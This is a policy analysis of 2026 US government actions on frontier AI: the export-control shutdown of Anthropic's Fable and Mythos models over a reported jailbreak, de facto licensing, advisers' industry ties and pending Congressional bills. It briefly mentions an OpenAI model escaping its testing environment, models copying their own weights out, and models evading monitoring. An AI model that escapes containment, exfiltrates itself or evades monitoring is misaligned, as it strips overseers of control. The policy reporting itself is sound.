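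More than two dozen former defense and intelligence officials, academics and technology policy leaders called the designation an "inappropriate use of executive authority" in a letter to Congress, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*. The signers came from across the political spectrum and included former CIA director Michael Hayden, legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation. They said Anthropic's two limits were mainstream positions, consistent with the Geneva Conventions and the Fourth Amendment, and wanted Congress to set the rules for both uses.

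Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, wrote in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that Anthropic had "overreached" by asking for restrictions beyond what the law requires, and that it should have taken its concerns to Congress. Her view is compatible with the letter, because even if Anthropic was wrong to insist on its terms, the Pentagon could have bought from another company without blacklisting Anthropic.

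By June the dispute had reached a federal appeals court, and the Defense Department said over two-thirds of it had stopped using Anthropic's models. But the NSA, which is part of the department, kept its contract and reportedly respected the company's limits, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. That makes it hard to believe the company was a danger to the supply chain. Ball said in the interview that he would have resigned over the designation if he had still been in the White House.

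### How two models disappeared

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with strict safeguards against misuse. Within days the government had forced both models off the market. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* pieced together the sequence from press reports:

1. The Commerce Department and CAISI tested Fable before its release and did not tell Anthropic to hold it back.
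2. Amazon researchers then got Fable to reveal flaws in some software. Amazon told Anthropic, and an independent security expert thought the findings were minor.
3. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter on a call with administration officials, who asked Amazon to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The NSA joined the discussions.
4. Officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. The company argued that the findings did not justify this, but failed to persuade Bessent or the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.
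5. Trump approved export controls. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the company could not keep the model out under such an order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

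The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. By the company's account, a user asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, in thousands of hours of testing.

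Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the law firm Steptoe notes that in one case the model also showed how someone could exploit a flaw. But the request was ordinary. To repair a program, a model has to find its flaws, and an attacker can use that information as easily as the program's owner can. A filter that blocked every such request would also stop defenders from fixing their software. The government did not publish answers to the important questions of how serious the flaws were and whether weaker models could find them.

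### An awkward legal basis

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. This makes sense for a blueprint, because an engineer who reads it can take the knowledge home. Fable's customers, by contrast, typed questions and got answers but never received the model's weights.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules a strained fit. One difficulty is that a model's answers do not exist until it generates them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could in principle have listed the models in a separate control category. But Biden's AI Diffusion Rule was supposed to provide the category for model weights, and Trump's officials had abandoned that rule.

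The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls of its kind. Anthropic obeyed it and negotiated, so the dispute ended without a ruling on whether the directive was lawful. Ball wants the courts to decide such questions, and thinks the most important ones concern the First Amendment. If making and using a language model is protected expression, the government would need a much stronger reason to switch one off. He accepts that a ruling to that effect would also limit regulation he might support, which is partly why he prefers regulating companies to regulating models.

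### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior staff to Washington, where they met Commerce officials, Cairncross and CAISI's director, Chris Fall. During the talks, it emerged that the White House was also annoyed that Anthropic had widened access to Mythos without telling it. The White House particularly objected to access for the South Korean company SK Telecom, because officials thought it had ties to China. Anthropic had already cut off SK Telecom's access when the White House asked.

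On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks in its models and deal with them, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also added a new safety filter, which CAISI tested.

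The government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, though the company was under no published order. On June 26, OpenAI previewed the model to what it called a "small group of trusted partners." *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article on the deeplearning.ai site, reports that the government selected the users. *Washington Clears GPT-5.6*, in the newsletter exploringchatgpt, reports that the public launch came after Commerce had lifted the controls on Anthropic.

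The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence that officials' feud with Anthropic was not their only reason for restricting Fable. After the directive, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were less frightened by Fable than eager to punish a company they had been fighting for almost a year. That motive alone would not explain why they held back OpenAI's model two weeks later. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own, and outsiders cannot tell how much of this difference was due to the models and how much to the feud.

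### Ball's "35 thoughts"

On June 26, the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, Ball published "35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do," whose opening appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI had announced about a week earlier that it was hiring him, so he was criticizing limits on his future employer's product as well as on Anthropic's.

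Ball argued that Trump's June 2 order, which set up a voluntary testing program, had really created an involuntary system of approval before release. One major problem, he wrote, was that nobody knew the requirements. Even the administration, he wrote, did not seem to know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarized the rest of Ball's argument in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Ball thought the security problems were real, and that it was backward to blame the people who had warned about them. In his view, the government had no plan because officials and others had insisted for so long that AI would never pose catastrophic risks, and it would refuse by default until it wrote rules. He also thought that the people choosing the standard did not understand AI and that those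 who did were not involved.

Ball's economic argument starts from the high cost of training a frontier model, much of which the developer recovers in the model's first few months, before competitors match it and prices fall. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (2026), Ball wrote that every week of delay cuts into those months.

Suppose a model would earn $6 billion in the 120 days before its rivals catch up. If the government keeps it off the market for 18 of those days, as it did with Fable, the developer loses 15% of that time, or $900 million. A 30-day wait would cost $1.5 billion. But if every rival also had to wait 30 days, they would catch up 30 days later and the developer would keep its full 120 days. Delays therefore hurt a developer most when its competitors don't have to wait, which is likely when officials decide case by case. Delays would also help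 foreign developers that never have to wait.

Ball also argued that companies are building data centers for a worldwide market. Nobody would spend $100 billion on one, he wrote, to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access." Permanent lists of approved companies would be a serious problem for this reason, but the June limits on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 were short-lived.

Ball's remedy would begin with the California, New York and Illinois laws and the safety plans that developers already publish. Private auditors would check whether companies follow them, and the government would supervise the auditors and back them with rewards and penalties. National security agencies would run their own tests and help defend against cyberattacks and biological threats. Ball expected companies to converge on good practice over several years, and thought the Great American AI Act,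 then a discussion draft, was close to what he wanted.

Mowshowitz called the plan a reasonable start and the least the country could do. He agreed with most of Ball's diagnosis, but thought some limits on access to the very best models were inevitable and necessary. The plan is also better suited to slow problems than to urgent ones, such as a newly discovered jailbreak. An auditor could have told officials how serious Amazon's findings were, but if they had been serious, someone in government would still have needed the power to act within hours.

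### The case for the administration

The administration said little publicly about its reasons, but its actions in June have a reasonable defense. A large technology company had warned officials about a model closely related to one that was exceptionally good at hacking. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and used legal force only after Anthropic resisted. They lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and by then Anthropic had a new filter and had promised to coordinate future launches.

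Even critics concede part of this. In their Lawfare essay *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) oppose the controls but accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. *Fables*, a post in the newsletter longerramblings, interprets the GPT-5.6 limits as evidence that the administration was applying a general principle rather than simply regarding Claude, Anthropic's family of models, as "bad and scary."

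Ball wrote that until that month it had been fair to ask whether the United States took catastrophic AI risk seriously, but that the answer was now an "unambiguous" yes. An account in the name of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, mocked the claim by asking why, if the government took even a pandemic seriously, it was not building emergency vaccine factories. Ball did not accept that as the test of whether the government was serious about AI risk.

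The evidence supports a narrower version of Ball's claim. Officials made a real sacrifice by switching off a popular American product, which is more convincing than a speech. But they were responding to the risk of hacking, and the June 2 order also covers only hacking. Ball also reported that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute, although its director joined the talks. A government that took the whole range of catastrophic risks seriously would be very unlikely to stop work at its main civilian testing center during a crisis.

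### Foreign customers and the senators' letter

The day after the directive, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that anyone could download and run without US permission. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the directive. The marketing surely was, but Z.ai could not have trained its model in a day. Chinese open models had also grown from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, to a majority, and most of that growth must have had other causes.

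Allied governments drew a similar lesson. At a G7 summit in mid-June, leaders reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would guarantee them access to advanced models. Ball said that while he was working on the AI Action Plan, foreign officials told him they feared the Americans would turn the models off when angry.

Some American companies were unhappy too. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cites a Politico report that people in the industry, which had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, were longing for Biden-style regulation.

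On August 3, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials to object to "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" decisions (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). They accept that the administration may have been responding to real dangers. But they argue that customers may build on Chinese models if they think Washington could cut off an American one at any moment.

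They asked nine questions and wanted answers within 30 days. The questions included what standard a model has to meet, which officials decide, which laws those officials rely on, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and whether officials had used the threat of export controls to make developers change their models. They ended the letter by calling for a public framework in law.

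Officials finished their testing framework that same month and kept it private. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only." In October 2026 Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* also concluded that a licensing system existed in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

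"Licensing" seems a fair description. Anthropic could not offer Fable until Lutnick wrote to it, and the government chose GPT-5.6's first users. But while an applicant for an ordinary license can read the requirements, a developer today has to guess what officials want or ask them privately, which favors companies with good connections.

### Who exercises the discretion

Without a published rule, policy depends heavily on which officials advise the president. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser who favored light-touch regulation, left at the end of June to start an outside institution on AI policy (Constantin 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). David Sacks had already stepped down as AI czar. Transformer reported that the Fable dispute had raised Lutnick's standing as a decision-maker on AI.

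In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Three senior CAISI officials were reportedly due to move to the White House. Influence had passed from technology investors to economic and intelligence officials. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly helped Clayton get the job, because he oversees the agency.

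The NSA may well be the right place for some of this work. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime." In June, Ball worried that the government might test models the public had never heard of against standards nobody was allowed to disclose. If VandeHei is right, much of that had happened by December.

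### The request to pause cryptography research

Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether they all did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

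On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA had already urged organizations to move to those standards. Three days after the announcement, the NSA disputed reports that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

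Discretion seems to have worked much better here than in June. The companies brought the problem to the government, which had experts who could understand it, and the reported request covered one line of research and no products. Secrecy also had a purpose, since a public order to stop would have shown every foreign intelligence service where to look. The main failing is that outsiders still do not know what the NSA asked for or whether the companies agreed.

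### What a statute would have changed

Two bills before Congress would give officials emergency powers over AI models, so one can ask how each would have applied to Fable.

| | June 2026 directive | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for acting | Not published | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident," such as mass deaths or a model evading monitoring |
| Who decides | Trump and the commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
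| Time limit | None announced; lasted 18 days | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Response must be proportionate |
| How a company can object | Private negotiation | Court review | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court |

A jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws would probably not have met either standard, so Fable would have stayed online. If officials had thought the danger was greater, they could still have acted the same day, but they would have had to cite a legal ground and defend it in court.

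A statute would not necessarily have ended the dispute sooner. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last two and a half times as long as the June controls did. Under the kill switch bill, Anthropic could have asked for reconsideration by June 14 and waited until June 19 for an answer, and an appeals court might then have taken months. Private bargaining restored Fable faster than most lawsuits could have. In return, Anthropic made a set of promises while its best products were switched off, and no judge ruled on whether the government was entitled to ask for them.

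The bills are less suited to the cryptography case. The companies had not caused a covered incident, and because they had not broken the encryption, it would have been hard to call the danger "imminent." Congress could write a broader power to cover discoveries like this one, but the broader the power, the more it would resemble the discretion it is supposed to replace. Informal requests will probably remain useful for dangers that legislators did not foresee. A law would help more with routine release decisions, because developers need to know the standard months in advance.

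Congress also can't easily take those decisions away from the president. At the end of June, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. If Congress created a commission to license frontier models, a president who disliked its decisions could fire its leaders. Mowshowitz, who thinks the ruling was bad, expects it to make nonpartisan AI regulation much harder.

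Ball agrees with the ruling and sees it as another argument for private auditors. Elected governments would decide how safe a model must be, and technical bodies outside the government would judge whether it meets that standard. A president could not fire the auditors but could fire the official who licenses them.

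## Do the advisers' industry ties weaken their agreement?

When Buchanan and Ball called for mandatory audits in May 2026, Buchanan was already advising Anthropic, one of the companies that auditors would examine. About six weeks later, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI, which auditors would also examine. Their agreement is persuasive partly because they served opposing presidents, but it would be much less persuasive if both had the same reason to please the AI industry.

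### What the two men do for the companies

Buchanan works mainly as an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University. The Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Ben Buchanan*, mentions that post and his White House service but not Anthropic. Around mid-2025, within months of his leaving government, the Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* called him an adviser to the company. The Times article disclosed the role in a parenthesis halfway through. Neither article explains what he does for Anthropic or what limits apply. The Dossier treats him as paid, which is likely, but offers no evidence.

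Ball has described his own role in much more detail. In *That Untravell'd World*, a newsletter post of June 18, he said he would start on July 6 as head of Strategic Futures, a new policy team that reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The team works on catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the job market, and relations between developers and governments, through proposals for legislation and OpenAI's internal rules. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ball distinguished the team from OpenAI's lobbying operation under Chris Lehane. The two teams' work is bound to overlap, since lobbyists need legislative proposals to promote.

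Ball does not need OpenAI's approval to publish his newsletter, social media posts or forthcoming book, and he says he would not have taken the job otherwise. He may be unable to comment on lawsuits, future products or confidential plans, though. Kwon told Axios, "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing" (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

Ball also wrote that he had been thinking about joining a developer for "a few months" before OpenAI approached him, so he may have been considering such a move while he and Buchanan were writing the joint article. He had no OpenAI job to disclose in May, but readers might still have wanted to know whether he was thinking about working for a developer.

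Ball's older ties bear more directly on audits. He was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations. According to the Revolving Door Project's profile of him, he also advises METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that supports outside audits and receives money from Fathom. A law requiring audits would give these groups more influence and perhaps more work.

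### Two charges that pull in opposite directions

The Dossier calls the joint article a "corporate memo" from Anthropic. It argues that large developers can easily afford audits, while "a team of seven engineers" cannot. It also argues that most people qualified to do the audits work for the big developers or for academics and think tanks that those companies support. It says such auditors would probably treat Anthropic's existing practices as the standard, and everyone else would have to copy them. In its view, the two former officials agree because "they ultimately answer to the same stakeholders."

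Other critics on the right make related complaints about Anthropic. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a March 2026 post by David Sacks about Biden's AI staff taking jobs there received nearly 60 million views. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

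The Dossier's complaint about cost is its weakest, because the main audit proposals exempt small developers. Its complaint about the auditors is stronger. The Dossier does not mention Ball's connections with Fathom and METR, but they illustrate how small the field is.

The Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that tracks movement between government and business, fears that the AI industry's hiring of former officials will lead to weak rules. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) describes such hiring as a way for the industry to get everything "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts." The group also keeps a list of what it calls AI villains around Trump. Its profile of Ball notes that he supports pre-emption of state AI laws, one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities, and that both he and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI reported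 spending $2.22 million on federal lobbying on AI and related subjects in the first half of 2026, not counting any industry spending on elections.

Taken literally, the critics' charges conflict. If strict rules benefit the biggest developers, those developers have no reason to hire people who will weaken the rules. The critics also disagree about Ball. The Dossier says he is helping to expand government, while the Revolving Door Project says he has spent his career on deregulation.

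Both charges could still be partly true of the same law. A large developer might like a federal audit that is easy for it to pass but expensive for a smaller rival, especially if the same law cancels stricter state rules. Whether the law would favor large developers therefore depends on how demanding the audit is, who has to undergo it and which state laws the federal law overrides. The joint article does not settle any of these details.

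### What happens to former officials

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry as of August 3. Its researchers looked for people who had worked in the executive branch and were now employees or directors of AI companies. They judged seniority from job titles and duties, and checked career histories against professional biographies and government records.

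The project defines the industry broadly, including chipmakers, defense companies, lobbying groups, consultants with AI clients and venture capital firms, as well as developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its count of 98 people is therefore a poor measure of how many officials went to work for the companies that audits would cover. The count also can't show how common such moves are without the total number of senior officials, since 98 would be nearly 10% of 1,000 but less than 2.5% of 4,000. The project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out career officials who wanted to stay, but argues that they could have found work outside AI.

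The Daily Beast lists Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly among Anthropic's hires. Chhabra had worked with Buchanan on the chip controls. Kelly, who joined the company in March 2025, had led the AI Safety Institute, which tested Anthropic's models. An official who may want a job with a developer has a reason to treat it leniently, and this risk is greatest for officials who test its products. These moves do not show that Chhabra or Kelly treated Anthropic leniently while in government.

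Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined the careers of 27 people who had led federal agencies' work on AI. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This is mild evidence against the idea that people use government service to get jobs in industry. But the sample is small, chief AI officers mostly manage how their own agencies use AI, and someone who came from industry could return there without changing direction.

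Buchanan fits the Brookings pattern fairly well, since he was an academic before and after his time in government. Ball worked at think tanks before and after his time in the White House, then joined an AI developer nearly a year after leaving government.

Anthropic has recruited Republicans too, which makes Sacks's complaint look one-sided. It appointed a policy official from Trump's first term to its board and hired lobbying firms with ties to each party, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*. The Daily Beast reported that Harrison Fields, a former deputy press secretary in Trump's White House, had been consulting for the company.

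The think tanks also have industry ties. Anthropic lists Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, as an adviser on national security and a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. CNAS nevertheless published Anne Neuberger's criticism that Anthropic had "overreached" in its dispute with the Pentagon. An organization's ties to a company are a good reason to look for independent support for its claims, even though they don't dictate what it publishes.

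### Did Buchanan's views follow his job?

Buchanan has answered a related charge about his time in government. The Washington Examiner reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $97 million to Buchanan's research center at Georgetown between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was on loan to the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month.

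In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz warned that officials hired this way might favor their organizations' funders. Buchanan replied to the Examiner that he "scrupulously complied" with legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had created the loan program to bring technical academics into government. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

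Buchanan has advised Anthropic. The company favors chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors, but its interest cannot explain his support for them, because he took that position before Anthropic existed, in a summer 2020 article on computing power and China. He told ChinaTalk that his view in office was "always maximalist," and he still wanted tighter controls in late 2025.

However, Buchanan's early influences had some connection to Anthropic. He told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal probably came from a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues who later founded the company. The paper showed that AI performance improves predictably with more computing power. Because Buchanan and Anthropic's founders drew similar conclusions from the same research, their agreement is only partly independent.

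It is harder to tell from the dates whether Buchanan's tie to Anthropic shaped his view on audits. In government, he defended a duty to report test results. After he began advising Anthropic, he and Tantum Collins wrote an essay that left testing voluntary, and about six months later he called for mandatory audits. Anthropic was moving in the same direction. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company supported disclosure laws in 2025 and in early 2026 helped pass the Illinois bill, which requires outside audits.

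In June 2026 Amodei went further than the joint article. He called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei gave Mythos as the main reason for his change of position, and Buchanan and Ball had cited it too. The order of events is consistent with Buchanan influencing the company, the company influencing him, or both reacting to Mythos.

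### Did Ball's?

Ball was interested in private oversight well before OpenAI hired him. In April 2025, while he was a fellow at Fathom, he wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). He proposed that government authorize private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In January 2026 he co-wrote the paper on frontier AI auditing, and in May he and Buchanan asked Congress to make audits compulsory.

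Over that year, Ball went from supporting an optional check with a legal reward to supporting a required one with no stated reward, which is less generous to developers. He reached that final position a month before OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) on June 3. If he was trying to please a future employer, he took a risk by committing himself before the company had published its plan.

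OpenAI's plan is compatible with his. According to a summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend changes but not block a release. Lehane (2026) wrote in July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that the plan would also require independent audits and incident reports. In September, in *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. He said OpenAI had previously not endorsed some of the four but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

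| Adviser and subject | Before the company role | Since then | What the company has sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan on chip exports | Strict controls | Strict controls | Strict controls |
| Buchanan on checks of developers | A duty to report test results | Voluntary testing, then compulsory audits | Disclosure, then compulsory testing and a power to block models |
| Ball on checks of developers | Optional certification, then compulsory audits | "Narrow and modest" collective action on serious risks | Compulsory audits and federal evaluations, with no power to block models |
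| Ball on state laws | A national pause to avoid a patchwork | Not covered in his first essay for OpenAI | Pre-emption of state laws on frontier safety |

The entry on state laws is the best support for the left's charge. Ball's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* proposed a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint describes pre-emption in far more detail than the methods and institutions needed to measure risk. A law like that could cancel state rules immediately, before the federal checks were finished. But Ball held his view long before he took the job, and he sounded friendlier to state laws in his June interview than in his draft statute. In the interview he praised the states as laboratories and welcomed the common disclosure rules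 in California, New York and Illinois.

Ball wrote that he took the job at OpenAI because he shared many of its leaders' objectives and values. Companies can get sympathetic experts this way without changing anyone's mind. Industry support may have less effect on experts' opinions than on which experts have the time, information and prominence to shape policy. Someone with equally good arguments against the companies' preferred rules is less likely to have a developer's support.

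### How much is the agreement worth?

Suppose a reader thinks a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each adviser is twice as likely to endorse a good proposal as a bad one. Two independent endorsements would raise the chance that the proposal is good to 80%. If shared interests meant the second adviser would always agree with the first, his endorsement would add nothing and the chance would be 67%. If both would endorse the proposal whether it was good or bad, the chance would stay at 50%.

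Chip controls come closest to the first case, because Buchanan held his view before Anthropic existed and Ball supported the controls in government. Their ties weaken their agreement on audits more, because both men now work with companies that want some form of outside check, and Ball had ties to groups that promote or perform such checks. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Google DeepMind was also moving toward the idea. When the largest developers all favor a rule, their support makes it easier to pass but is not good evidence that the rule is strict.

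Buchanan and Ball's industry ties don't make their proposal wrong. Anyone can check whether OpenBSD had a 27-year-old flaw or whether a draft law lets developers choose their own auditors. The ties matter more where outsiders have to trust the two men's judgment, such as on how dangerous an unreleased model is or how well a developer's safeguards work. If Buchanan gave a fuller account of his duties and pay, readers could better decide how much to trust him on those questions.

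Comparing dates also cannot show what either man has chosen not to say. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, his first essay as an OpenAI employee, Ball (2026) warned against letting any company or oligopoly control the economy. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to take uncontrolled AI seriously, but did not mention that the models involved were OpenAI's. Because OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in, Ball's exception for lawsuits may prevent him from discussing it freely. If he stays silent, readers cannot tell whether he agrees with how OpenAI handled it.

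## Why has agreement among experts not become federal law?

By December 8, 2026, seven months after Buchanan and Ball's article, Congress had not passed a federal audit law, although former advisers to both presidents and several of the largest developers favored outside checks. Buchanan and Ball had agreed on what auditors should examine, but Congress also had to decide which state laws to override, who would run the safety tests and whether officials could stop a release. Lawmakers, companies and safety groups disagreed on those questions.

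### Two letters about Mythos

Nine days after the article appeared, 35 House members (19 Republicans and 16 Democrats) wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They warned that models like Mythos could find software flaws faster than anyone could patch them (Rep. Latta's office, 2026).

The members asked Cairncross to bring agencies and companies together to plan for a surge in reports of software flaws, work out which software the country most depends on, and help the owners of critical infrastructure install fixes. They also wanted a voluntary framework for giving trusted defenders early access to new models, and a way to spot sudden jumps in AI abilities, including in automated AI research. They said the government might sometimes have to patch software without its owner's consent. Trump's June 2 order partly overlapped with these requests through its clearinghouse for software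 flaws and its provision for voluntary early access to models.

Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, wrote to five senior officials on the same day. His letter, which appears in his office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), went beyond hacking to address the loss of control over AI systems. He asked what officials would do if a company refused, "for financial or political reasons," to share information or give them access to a model. He also asked when reporting should be mandatory, for example if China stole a model's weights or if a model tried to copy its own weights out of the company. But he wanted the United States to automate AI research before China did, and he rejected arms control agreements with Beijing.

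The letters are good evidence that members of both parties took the danger seriously. In them, the members asked the administration for briefings and plans, but neither letter proposed a law or mentioned audits. Even Banks raised compulsory reporting only as a question.

### From a broad draft to a narrower bill

Three weeks later, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of their Great American AI Act. It combined audits of frontier developers with measures on the workforce and on sharing information about cyber threats. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. For three years it would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year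 preemption of state laws* (2026).

That last provision drew most of the opposition. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose any ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn a floor under state protections into "a federal ceiling."

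On July 23 the sponsors introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that comments on the first draft had led to a better bill. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it "not perfect" but wanted something this Congress could pass. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an OpenAI model's escape from its testing environment, which had become public that week.

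The new bill would override fewer state laws, mainly those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and neither had voted on it by early September.

### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. According to Stan, it would also have overridden state AI laws and created a duty of care, a legal obligation for developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

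The senators came close to a deal in July. Newsquawk, relaying a report by Punchbowl, attributed the delay to Anthropic. The company wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

Cruz had planned to hold a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess. He canceled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On July 30, Klobuchar promised that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

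The senators made progress in early September. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce their bill the following week. According to people familiar with the talks, cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), much of the motivation came from the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction.

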